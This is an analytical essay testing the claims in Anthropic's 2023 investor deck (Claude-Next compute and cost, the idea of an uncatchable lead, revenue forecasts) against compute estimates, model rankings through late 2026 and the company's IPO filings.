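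Anthropic may have written the deck before GPT-4 came out, which would explain why it treated 10²⁵ as a frontier figure. The comparison would still be wrong, since PaLM was a year old by then. The comparison was not in quotation marks, so it was probably the reporters' own. The mistake may have come from the abbreviation "FLOPs", which can mean either a total number of operations or a speed in operations per second. AIwire, for instance, compared the figure with Frontier, then the world's fastest supercomputer, which had a peak speed of 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. Anyone who took 10²⁵ for a speed would conclude that Anthropic needed about nine million Frontiers. As a total number of operations, 10²⁵ would take one Frontier about 105 days at its peak speed, and would take less time on machines that use the lower-precision numbers common in AI training.

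The same number, 10²⁵ FLOP, soon became the EU AI Act's threshold for identifying models that pose "systemic risks", as Epoch AI notes. By the middle of 2025, Epoch AI had counted 33 publicly disclosed models that had probably reached it, from developers that included Mistral in France, Zhipu in China and the Saudi oil company Aramco. The compute in the deck was enough to match the leaders of early 2023, but not enough to keep a lab far ahead of them.

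### What a billion dollars could buy

The A100, Nvidia's main training chip before the H100, can perform 312 trillion operations a second. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 22 million GPU-hours at 40% of that speed. It costs about $33 million at an assumed rental price of $1.50 an hour, a thirtieth of the reported $1 billion.

Even under harsher assumptions of 30% utilization and $4 an hour, the run costs about $119 million, well short of $1 billion. To spend the full $1 billion on one run at the original price, Anthropic would have needed to train a model with about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 30 times the reported figure.

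Unlike the dollar figure, the cluster size fits the compute figure well. At 40% utilization, 10,000 A100s would finish the run in about 93 days and 30,000 would finish it in about 31, both ordinary lengths for a large training run.

The $1 billion was most likely a budget for the whole company over 18 months, with the final training run a small part of it. A lab cannot easily rent 25,000 GPUs for five weeks and then return them. At $1.50 per GPU-hour, that many A100s would cost about $490 million over 18 months, and the final run would occupy them for 37 days. Anthropic could use them the rest of the time to test ideas, train small models for fitting scaling curves, and serve Claude to customers.

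In January 2025, Amodei described AI companies in similar terms in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He wrote that both DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and its American competitors had many more chips than they used for their headline models, and that the rest went to research and development and sometimes to larger models that were not ready or had "needed more than one try to get right". He put the price of 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the family that includes the H100, at about $1 billion. A company that set out in 2023 to buy "tens of thousands of GPUs" could have spent most of its $1 billion on hardware that it would still own after the training run.

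Anthropic's later accounts allow a rough estimate of the other costs. It spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, out of operating expenses of $12.65 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $1.20 billion of the company's $2.33 billion compute bill in the first half of that year went to training, research and internal use. If Anthropic had divided the deck's $1 billion in the same way, about $300 million would have gone to those uses, and a $33 million run would have taken about a ninth of that. The proportions in 2023 were surely different, because the company had few customers to serve, but a $33 million run would not be strange in a $1 billion plan.

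### Whether the reported figure was a mistake

The deck's compute figure may have the wrong exponent. GPT-4 used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If "ten times more capable" loosely meant ten times GPT-4's compute, Claude-Next would have needed about 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the A100 price, that run would cost about $700 million, which would explain a budget of $1 billion. It would also match Amodei's public forecast of a $1 billion model in 2024, when the deck's 18 months would end.

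The same method also works with the smaller number, though. PaLM was the largest model whose developer had published its details, and ten times its compute is 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A reporter could fairly describe that as "on the order of" 10²⁵.

The size of the cluster is some reason to prefer the smaller compute figure, which is the one reported. On 25,000 A100s, a run of 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than two years, longer than the whole plan. The same number of H100s would take about eight months, so the larger model was possible only if Anthropic could quickly get that many of the newest chips. The smaller run would not depend on that. On balance, the reported FLOP figure is probably what Anthropic wrote, and the errors are the comparison with existing models and, in some retellings, the claim that one model would cost $1 billion.

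As reported, the deck's plan was to build a model of about GPT-4's scale and to acquire the chips and staff to keep building more. This weakens the common reading that Anthropic asked for a billion dollars to build a model vastly larger than any in existence.

### The money that followed

Anthropic passed the deck's two-year fundraising target in 2023, when its Series C and the commitments from Amazon and Google came to about $6.5 billion. By the end of the two years, in April 2025, a second Amazon investment, more money from Google and the Series E had brought the total to about $15 billion, three times the maximum it had sought.

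Amazon has paid Anthropic money, not just committed it. Amazon's most recent quarterly report records $8.0 billion invested from 2023 to 2025 in convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a Cape Fear Advisors newsletter series on Anthropic's finances. Some of that money may have arrived after April 2025.

Anthropic also spent far more than it had planned. Reuters reported that its compute bill tripled to $7.33 billion in 2025, which puts the 2024 bill at about $2.4 billion. The 18 months covered by the deck ended around October 2024. Unless almost 60% of 2024's compute spending came in the last three months of the year, Anthropic spent more than $1 billion on compute that year before the period ended. That amount excludes salaries and anything it spent in 2023.

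Reuters' *Anthropic sees revenue potentially soaring to $34.5 billion in 2027* cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that Anthropic burned through $5.6 billion of cash in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with a $2.4 billion compute bill. One possible reason for the gap is that cash burn includes payments for capacity the company has not used yet, which are counted as expenses only later. On either figure, the deck greatly understated what Anthropic would spend.

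### Claude-Next and the models Anthropic released

Anthropic never released a model named Claude-Next. It released Claude 2 in July 2023, three Claude 3 models (the largest was Opus) in March 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. The last two releases came within 18 months of TechCrunch's article and are the natural candidates for Claude-Next.

Anthropic does not publish its training compute, so the table uses estimates from Epoch AI.

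| Model | Released | Estimated training compute | Compared with GPT-4 | Epoch AI's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Same | Low precision |
| Claude 2 | July 2023 | Not on the list of models above 10²⁵ | Unknown | None given |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.8 times | Low precision |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.7 times | Low precision |
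| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.6 times | Low precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 7 times | Speculative |

These numbers are rough estimates. For Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Epoch AI fitted curves relating test scores to compute for models whose compute it knew, then used the curves to estimate compute from the two Claude models' scores. When it tried this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's compute at between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. For Claude Opus 4, it relied mainly on the model's likely size relative to its predecessors and gave a range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

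Anthropic seems to have reached the compute in the deck ahead of schedule. Claude 3 Opus probably used about 10²⁵ FLOP and came out 11 months after the article. If that figure was the plan for Claude-Next, then Claude 3 Opus was roughly the model Anthropic had planned. If the plan was for ten times GPT-4's compute, Anthropic fell far short in 2024 and may have come close with Claude Opus 4, seven months late.

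The cost of the released models also fits the smaller plan. Amodei wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a mid-sized model that cost "a few $10M's to train". The table's estimate of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP is compatible with this, since that much compute costs about $50 million on H100s at 40% utilization and an assumed $2 per GPU-hour. Both figures are rough, but they come from different kinds of evidence and are far below $1 billion.

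Amodei had a reason to show that his own costs were modest, because he was responding to claims that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions. He also denied a rumour that training the model had involved a larger or more expensive one. He said that labs sometimes train bigger models that aren't ready, but he did not say whether Anthropic had done so. Anthropic could have trained an expensive Claude-Next without releasing it, though no evidence of one has surfaced.

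"Ten times more capable" is harder to check because capability has no agreed unit. Epoch AI publishes an index that combines many tests into one score. GPT-5 scores 150 on it, and GPT-5.2, released four months later, scores 152. The index measures distances between models, so it would be meaningless to say that one model has ten times the score of another.

Effective compute is a better candidate. It counts improvements in training methods as additional compute, so a lab that learns to get the same result from half the compute has doubled its effective compute. In the DeepSeek essay, Amodei guessed that such improvements multiplied effective compute by about four each year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4, and over that period this rate would give a factor of 5.7. Multiplying that by the 1.7-fold increase in raw compute shown in the table gives about ten.

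This close match is unreliable. Amodei also cited an estimate of 1.68-fold a year that his team had published in 2020, and that rate gives a total of only about 3.3. His fourfold guess seems to include better hardware as well, in which case the calculation counts some gains twice. If the compute estimates are about right, by mid-2024 Anthropic had a model between three and ten times ahead of GPT-4 on this measure.

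Ten times the effective compute also does not produce ten times the ability. Amodei illustrated scaling with a made-up example in which a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%, so each tenfold increase in cost adds 20 percentage points. He argued that such gains have huge practical implications, and they may, but an investor who read "ten times more capable" in a deck would probably not have imagined a gain of 20 percentage points.

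The one clear tenfold gain was in price rather than capability. By Amodei's account, Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the original GPT-4 on almost all benchmarks at about a tenth of the price to customers. A price drop that large is arguably worth more to a business than a higher test score.

Anthropic's models had not automated large portions of the economy by the end of the 18 months. The company's revenue in 2024 was $386 million, about what one mid-sized company might earn. But Anthropic had written only that its models "could begin to" do this, and the sentence, at least as TechCrunch quoted it, contained no date.

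## The claim that early leaders could not be caught

The deck's other well-known prediction did include a date. Anthropic wrote that it believed "companies that train the best 2025/26 models" would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up "in subsequent cycles", presumably meaning later generations of models. The prediction mattered to investors because high profits require something that holds rivals back.

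### Who "anyone" was

People who follow AI safety have argued online about whom Anthropic meant by "anyone". Some think it meant newcomers, so that a few companies would lead by 2026 and nobody else could afford to join them, but the leaders could still overtake one another. Others take the word literally, which would mean that even OpenAI could not catch up.

The case for the narrow reading is that a newcomer could spend $10 billion, build the best model in the world, and still end up in third place with few customers. The established companies could cut their prices or release improvements they had been holding back. Investors who foresee this will not fund the newcomer. Intel and AMD enjoyed a similar position in PC processors. If AI works the same way, Anthropic could stay level with OpenAI, or slightly behind it, and no other company could catch it. This reading also weakens the accusation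 that Anthropic deceived people by telling investors it aimed for an insurmountable lead while telling others it would avoid one.

Those who prefer the broad reading argue that the audience was investors, few of whom would put billions into a company that planned only to match a larger rival.

The plural "companies" fits the narrow reading better, since Anthropic evidently expected more than one winner. An investor skimming the slides could still have come away with the broad reading. If OpenAI and Anthropic keep overtaking each other, only the broad reading is wrong, but both are wrong if a company from outside the leading group reaches the front.

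### What could make a lead last

The simplest mechanism is that a company with the best model can sell more or charge more and spend the income on its next training run, while its rivals have to persuade investors to fund theirs. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 alone was more than twice what it had hoped in 2023 to raise over two years. But Google and Meta can fund training from their advertising businesses even if their models sell badly, so this mechanism mostly threatens start-ups.

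A leader may also improve faster because its AI does part of the research. The company with the best model would have the most help in building a still better one. This process is called recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic's 2026 prospectus includes a plan for it.

Customers are another possible source of advantage. A lab that serves millions of people can see which tasks its model fails at and train its next model on similar tasks. This advantage is probably the weakest, because business customers often forbid labs from training on their data, and a rival can pay experts to write practice tasks.

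Finally, chips and capital may run short. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. Data centres are slow to build, so a lab that reserved capacity early can train models while a latecomer waits. The same newsletter reported that the largest cloud companies had quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4's release. Those companies own the data centres, so a shortage hurts them less than it hurts a start-up that has to rent.

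### What wears a lead down

Competitors can copy a leading lab's advance within months. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely known model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek released R1 about four months later, and Amodei judged that R1 essentially replicated OpenAI's work, at a similar scale and with similar results. He also expected both American and Chinese labs to adopt DeepSeek's efficiency improvements soon.

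A follower can also use distillation, training its model on the outputs of a rival's better one. The follower then gets worked solutions to hard problems for the price of querying the rival's model, without paying to discover them as the rival did. Amodei took no position on reports that DeepSeek had distilled Western models, but the following month he discussed technical defences against distillation and espionage in a *ChinaTalk* interview with Schneider (2025).

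Employees take knowledge with them when they leave, and Anthropic itself is the best example. Its founders had worked on GPT-3 and scaling laws at OpenAI, and a little over three years after they left, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index of model capability.

The cost of reaching a given capability also falls over time. If it falls fourfold a year, as Amodei guesses, a lab four months behind pays about 63% of what the leader paid for the same capability, and a lab a year behind pays 25%. He used this reasoning to argue that DeepSeek-V3 was not exceptional, since a model somewhat worse than the American ones of a year earlier should cost about an eighth as much to train. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less, and suggests that a company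 would struggle to keep a market advantage with a fixed level of capability.

Falling costs also help the leader, which can spend the savings on a better model, as Amodei expected labs to do. A company therefore has to keep spending to maintain its lead.

### A lag that stays the same

AI-assisted research sounds like the most decisive of the leader's advantages, but on its own it does not stop a follower from keeping pace. Let A be a lab's capability and t the time in months, and suppose that a lab's speed of improvement depends only on how capable its AI already is:

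dA/dt = f(A)

If better AI speeds up research, then f rises with A. Now let two labs obey the same rule, with one four months behind the other. The follower goes through the same steps at the same speeds, so at every later date

A_follower(t) = A_leader(t − 4)

The lag stays at four months however strong the feedback is, but the gap in capability grows. That gap equals whatever the leader has achieved in its last four months.

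For example, two labs might each make one unit of progress a month until they reach a threshold at which their AI doubles the speed of research. If the follower is four units short of the threshold when the leader reaches it, the follower needs four months to get there, while the leader covers eight units. After that, both move at double speed. A year after the leader crossed the threshold, it is 24 units past it and the follower is 16 units past it. The gap has grown from four units to eight, but the follower is still only four months behind, because both labs now cover two units a month.

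The result changes if the leader's position affects the follower. The table gives three versions of the example, all measured a year after the leader crosses the threshold.

| What happens to the follower | Leader's progress past the threshold | Follower's progress | Gap in capability | Lag in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It speeds up when it reaches the threshold itself | 24 | 16 | 8 | 4 months |
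| It never speeds up, because it cannot get enough chips | 24 | 8 | 16 | 8 months |
| It rents the leader's AI and speeds up on the same day as the leader | 24 | 20 | 4 | 2 months |

The lag keeps growing by half a month every month if the follower cannot get chips, but it is half what it was at the start if the follower can rent the leader's AI. Anthropic earns its money by selling access to Claude, so if it kept its best model to itself to protect a research lead, it would lose the revenue that pays for the next model.

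Improvements available to both labs also help the follower catch up. When Nvidia releases a faster chip, the leader and the follower can buy it on the same date. The follower, which is at an earlier stage, then gets through that stage faster than the leader did with older chips, so the lag shrinks.

A constant lag can still be dangerous. If research speed kept doubling, four months might eventually bring more progress than the previous ten years, and the leader could use its temporary advantage to buy up the available chips or convince investors that backing anyone else was hopeless. In both cases, though, the lead would last because the leader had changed the follower's resources or choices, and not through faster research alone.

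### The 2025 essay on export controls

Amodei returned to the idea of a lasting lead in January 2025, when he wrote about DeepSeek and American restrictions on selling chips to China. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and thought building it would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. If China could not get that many chips, he argued, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. Since AI can eventually help build smarter AI, he wrote, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

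In this argument, a group of countries holds the lead. Amodei was sure that multiple American companies would have the chips they needed, and he did not suggest that one of them could shut out the rest. He was also more cautious than Anthropic had been in the deck, saying that a durable advantage was possible but that it was unclear whether the lead would last.

His argument includes the condition the lag model requires, because export controls take chips away from the follower. DeepSeek had still managed to get hardware, and he guessed that its reported 50,000 chips were within a factor of two or three of what the major American labs had. But he argued that controls might work later, because a country can hide $1 billion of chip purchases but would struggle to hide $100 billion. He therefore expected the gap to grow greatly with the next generation of data centres.

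This makes the essay poor support for the deck's prediction. A government can restrict chip sales to another country, but Anthropic has no comparable power over OpenAI, Google or Meta. At most, export controls would keep Chinese companies out of the leading group, which is part of the narrow reading.

404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* criticized Amodei's essay as an ultimatum to choose between a world dominated by American-owned AI and one dominated by Chinese-owned AI. Anthropic stands to gain when a rival cannot get chips. Amodei wrote that he wanted to prevent authoritarian governments from gaining military dominance, and that everyone should share in AI's benefits to science and medicine.

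Amodei predicted in the essay that several companies could make good reasoning models only "temporarily", because labs were still spending little on that kind of training, and that this would soon end as spending rose. Seventeen months later, according to Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai all had models at or above the level of GPT-5, the world's best in August 2025. The gaps between companies had widened, though, and the three Chinese companies trailed the best model by then by 8 to 10 points.

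### Lead changes since GPT-4

The same index is the best long-run record of who was ahead. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. From then until June 2026, Epoch AI counted 17 leading models. Their median stay at the top was about seven weeks, and the longest was 98 days, by OpenAI's o1.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive* offers two explanations. GPT-4 may have been an outlier that rivals needed a year to match, or competition may have become much fiercer since. Both are probably true, but neither supports the broad reading, under which leads should have grown longer as 2026 approached.

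The Decoder also reported that the lead "changed hands 17 times", which overstates how often one company overtook another. Epoch AI counted every change in the leading model, even when a company replaced its own. In December 2024, for example, OpenAI's o1 took first place from OpenAI's o1-mini, and together the two led for 194 days.

The lead changed much less often in the last year of the data when counted by company. By the published scores, OpenAI held first place from 10 June 2025 until at least the middle of June 2026, except for 23 days in late 2025 when Google's Gemini 3 Pro was ahead. Someone looking only at the company rankings might conclude that the broad reading was coming true, with OpenAI as the winner.

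The margins were tiny, however. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 161.0, and their wide uncertainty ranges overlapped. The scores also shift when Epoch AI adds tests. In the edition Epoch AI used for a study ending in May 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored high enough to have led for two weeks that February and March. Epoch AI counts any increase in score as a change of leader, and says several leads would last moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases. OpenAI stayed first by replacing its best model about every two months, and its closest rivals were never far behind.

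The economist Brad DeLong wrote in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI* that if the top model's lead over other models on the index had really shrunk from 26% to 6%, AI was no longer a "winner-take-all" business. He may be right, but the percentages are a poor reason to think so, because ratios of scores on this index mean little.

### Newcomers and open models

Two companies founded in 2023, the year of the deck, have tested how hard it is to enter the field. One is Elon Musk's xAI, whose Grok 4, released in July 2025, scored 147.1 on Epoch AI's index, the same as OpenAI's o3 from that April. So a well-funded newcomer got within a few months of the leading models in about two years.

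xAI had fallen behind by April 2026, when its Grok 4.3 Beta scored 148.9, nine points below the best model then available. *August 2026* (2026), a roundup by the marketing firm Green Flag Digital, put xAI back in the "frontier group" with Grok 4.6. But Grok 4.7 ranked only 29th for building web pages in late November, according to user votes reported in *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

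The case also weakens the idea that compute alone decides who leads. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly eight times its estimate for GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored three points higher. Epoch AI labels both estimates speculative, so the true ratio could be quite different.

DeepSeek took the opposite approach and stayed behind at low cost. In January 2025, Amodei put its V3 model close in performance to American models seven to ten months older. In April 2026, its V4-Pro scored 149.7, almost the same as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight and a half months earlier. The two comparisons use different methods, but they suggest that DeepSeek's lag hardly changed in 16 months, as the model of two labs with the same growth rule would predict. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called DeepSeek a "fast follower", according to Windows Central's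 *Anthropic CEO predicts China holding competitive advantage over the US*.

Epoch AI estimates that V4-Pro used 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a seventh of its estimate for GPT-5. This is almost exactly the compute reported for Claude-Next in 2023, and three years later it was enough to build a model at the level of GPT-5.

DeepSeek publishes its models as open weights, so anyone can download and run them. Epoch AI estimated how far the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, its researchers took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model had not been significantly better than it. The lag averaged four months, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

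Four months is a low estimate, because the test counts the open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of simulated rescorings. When the researchers required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months. The average gap was 8 points, which Epoch AI compared to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, models OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

The researchers gave two more reasons the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones. The leading labs also do not always release their best models.

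A change in another index supports the point about private tests. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models, revised its index so that 60% of it rests on private test sets or answers that developers cannot see. The revision widened the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model from 3 points to 12. Even the 12-point figure understates the gap, because that open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was not yet available to download. The best models that people could download scored 32, compared with 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 36 for Anthropic's small, cheap Claude Haiku 5.5.

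The jump from 3 points to 12 came from new tests, so it is weak evidence on whether open models were falling further behind over time. But it suggests that comparisons based on public tests had made the followers look closer to the leader than they were. On a set of scientific research tasks, the best downloadable model passed 13% and the leader passed 63%. A follower that looks four months behind on familiar tests may be much further behind on such work.

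### The rankings at the end of 2026

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released flagship models within ten days in November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Anthropic's came just before its stock market listing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reported that Fable 5.2 beat Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on many tests, though Gemini led on one that measures business workflows.

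Different rankings put different companies in front. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* said "the frontier changed hands again this week" after Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra topped Epoch AI's index, although neither met the standard Epoch AI expects of its own employees. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, but called it bad at software engineering.

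| Ranking | What it measures | In first place | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, mid-November | Nine tests of work, coding, science and knowledge | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | PYMNTS |
| Epoch AI index, November | Combined score from many tests | Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in the top two places | Hong |
| GDPx, late November | Professional tasks in 11 fields | GPT-6.2 Astra | Kan and colleagues |
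| Arena overall, 23–29 November | Blind votes by users | Google's Gemini 4 Carbon | IT之家 |
| Arena web pages, 23–29 November | Blind votes by users | Claude Fable 5.2, two points ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 | IT之家 |

Three companies thus shared first place, and each had strengths the others lacked. Lee had reported the same split earlier in the autumn in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, which gave GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, with Astra ahead in mathematics and Fable in software. An investor who expected one general leader that no rival could catch would have been disappointed. A company could still build a durable lead in one valuable field, though, and Anthropic has the best claim to having done so in coding.

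The companies trailing these three were harder to rank. Meta set up a new AI lab in 2025 after its Llama 4 models disappointed, and by late November 2026 its Muse Wonder model was fourth in the overall user vote, tied on points with the third-placed model. The best Chinese model in that vote came 22nd but was only 39 points below the leader. Under the usual formula for such scores, a gap that size means voters would prefer the leader about 56% of the time. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro had the top score on one of the nine tests in the Artificial Analysis index, even though its developer, Moonshot, was founded only in 2023.

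### What would refute the claim

None of this settles the prediction, which concerns the cycles after the 2025/26 models. The flagships of November 2026 belong to the generation that was supposed to decide the winners, so only a model trained for 2027 or later could disprove the prediction. Results so far can only indicate whether the mechanisms expected to produce a lasting lead were already working.

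Read broadly, the claim that early leaders could not be caught was wrong. By late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were close enough that which one ranked first depended on the test, so none was too far ahead for the other two to catch. Rankings cover only models that outsiders can test, and a lab might have a much better model in private. But a large hidden lead should eventually show up as a release that beats every rival on nearly every test and stays ahead for many months.

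The narrow reading has held up better. The companies at the top of the broad rankings were all working on AI before the deck appeared, and the newcomers of 2023 were still behind them. A company other than OpenAI, Anthropic or Google could refute it by taking first place on a broad set of mostly private tests in 2027 or 2028 and staying at or near the top with its next model. Meta is the most likely candidate, but a company of its size was hardly a newcomer in 2023, so a win by DeepSeek, Moonshot or xAI would be much clearer evidence.

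A steady lag would be the hardest outcome to judge. If a follower always stayed eight months behind, Anthropic would have been literally right, but the follower could still take a lot of business. In November 2026, Alibaba charged $4.50 per million output tokens for Qwen4-Max, while Anthropic charged $40 for Fable 5.2, down from $50. Kan and colleagues wrote that "many tasks already can't justify paying for Fable 5.2," although they expected the most valuable work to go to the best models.

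Investors can therefore judge the claim by whether the lag grows. In the example of a follower that cannot get chips, it doubled from four months to eight within a year. Epoch AI found that the lag for open-weight models also grew, but only from three months to four, and the two figures cover very different lengths of time. If the lag is still between four and eight months at the end of 2028, the leaders will have stayed ahead but not out of reach. Because Anthropic set no end date for "subsequent cycles", its prediction can never be confirmed, though a rival could disprove it at any time by catching up.

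## Revenue forecasts and the 2026 prospectus

Anthropic's revenue forecasts are easier to check than its claim about an uncatchable lead, because the company had to disclose its past revenue before listing its shares. It took in $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to extraETF's *Anthropic IPO 2026* (2026), a German investment site's summary of the filing of 26 October. Annual revenue grew about ninefold in 2024 and twelvefold in 2025. In an amendment on 2 November, Anthropic reported revenue of $33.24 billion for the first nine months of 2026, according to ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026).

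### The forecasts against the results

Anthropic has never published a list of its forecasts. Outsiders know of them from interviews, leaks and press reports. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, which reconstructed the company's finances before the filing, warned that this material was unaudited. The table's 2026 forecast comes from Investor.bg's *Anthropic планира листване още през 2026 г*, a Bulgarian report from December 2025 that drew on Reuters and the Financial Times.

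| When | Forecast | Kind of figure | Source | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $100 million in the first year | Not stated | Amodei, recalling it on Cheeky Pint in 2025 | $41 million of revenue in 2023; run rate of roughly $100 million at the end of it |
| Early 2025 | Up to $34.5 billion in 2027 | Best case | Reuters, citing The Information | About $35.3 billion in the twelve months to September 2026 |
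| Late 2025 | About $26 billion in 2026 | Upper end of a range, probably a run rate | Investor.bg | Run rate passed it between February and May 2026 |
| February 2026 | $100 billion at the end of 2026 | Run rate, given as an illustration | Amodei, on the Dwarkesh Podcast | $67.8 billion, from third-quarter revenue multiplied by four |
| 2026 | $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028 | Revenue, case not stated | Press reports | Too early to judge |
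| 2026 | Revenue in 2030, at a value that differs between outlets | Bank's projection | Goldman Sachs, through press reports | Too early to judge |

Amodei's 2023 forecast of $100 million was far too high if he meant revenue for the year, but about right if he meant the run rate at the end of it. Anthropic released Claude only in March 2023, and its revenue that year was less than half of $100 million. But its run rate grew tenfold during 2024 to about $1 billion at the start of 2025, so it must have been near $100 million at the start of 2024. The investors who called the figure crazy were wrong within a year or so on either reading.

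The 2027 forecast was optimistic, since Reuters reported only that Anthropic's revenue could "potentially" reach $34.5 billion. The company passed that amount in the twelve months to September 2026, fifteen months before the end of 2027.

Investor.bg described the $26 billion as nearly triple Anthropic's annual revenue. Tripling the company's 2025 revenue of $4.59 billion gives less than $14 billion, so the comparison must have used a different figure. A run rate of about $9 billion fits, and it is close to the $10 billion that Amodei gave for the start of 2026. Anthropic passed $26 billion at least seven months early if that figure was also a run rate, or by the end of September if it was revenue for all of 2026.

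The forecasts known to have come from Anthropic since 2025 were too low. In the third quarter of 2026, the company was earning revenue at 2.6 times the pace it had projected for the year. This was good for investors who had bought shares based on those forecasts, but a company that uses such forecasts to order chips two years ahead will order far too few.

The record is also a biased sample. Investors can study these numbers because Anthropic succeeded, and a start-up that made similar forecasts and failed would never have filed a prospectus.

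### Growth by quarter

Of these figures, only Amodei's illustration of tenfold growth could still prove too high in 2026. The quarterly revenue figures in the table are calculated from the half-year and nine-month totals in the filing.

| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | $0.38 billion | Not available |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $0.79 billion | 109% |
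| Third quarter of 2025 | $1.38 billion | 76% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $2.05 billion | 48% |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.73 billion | 131% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.56 billion | 144% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | 47% |

These figures show that Anthropic did not exaggerate the run rates it gave while it was still private. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) put the company's annualized revenue at $1.4 billion in March 2025, $3 billion in May and nearly $4.5 billion in July. Multiplying the filing's revenue for the quarters containing those months by four gives $1.5 billion, $3.1 billion and $5.5 billion.

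Growth of 47% a quarter would multiply revenue by about 4.6 in a year. That is close to fivefold growth, which Amodei had said would bankrupt a company that had ordered compute for tenfold growth. But one slow quarter doesn't establish a trend. Growth was just as slow at the end of 2025, and the two fastest quarters in the table followed.

If Anthropic's revenue grew 47% again in the fourth quarter of 2026, it would reach $24.9 billion, or $99.5 billion annualized, and the run rate would have grown almost exactly tenfold over the year. Tenfold growth in full-year revenue is much easier to reach. It required only $12.7 billion in the fourth quarter, less than Anthropic had already earned in the third. The claim that Anthropic grew tenfold in 2026 could therefore be true even if its run rate fell well short of $100 billion.

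In a commentary on the S-1, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) blamed the slowdown partly on the models. He wrote that customers disliked several of Anthropic's releases that year, while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentioned claims that demand is seasonal, and he expected the newer Opus 5.5 to revive sales. If he is right, Anthropic's revenue depends heavily on how its newest model compares with its rivals' newest models, and a lab's growth can fall by half in a quarter even if its own models don't get worse.

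It is also unclear how much of the revenue came from competitors. Developers who distil Claude must buy the outputs they train on, so distillation adds to Anthropic's sales while helping rivals catch up. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* noted that Anthropic had been trying to limit distillation but had not detailed its effect on revenue in the amendment.

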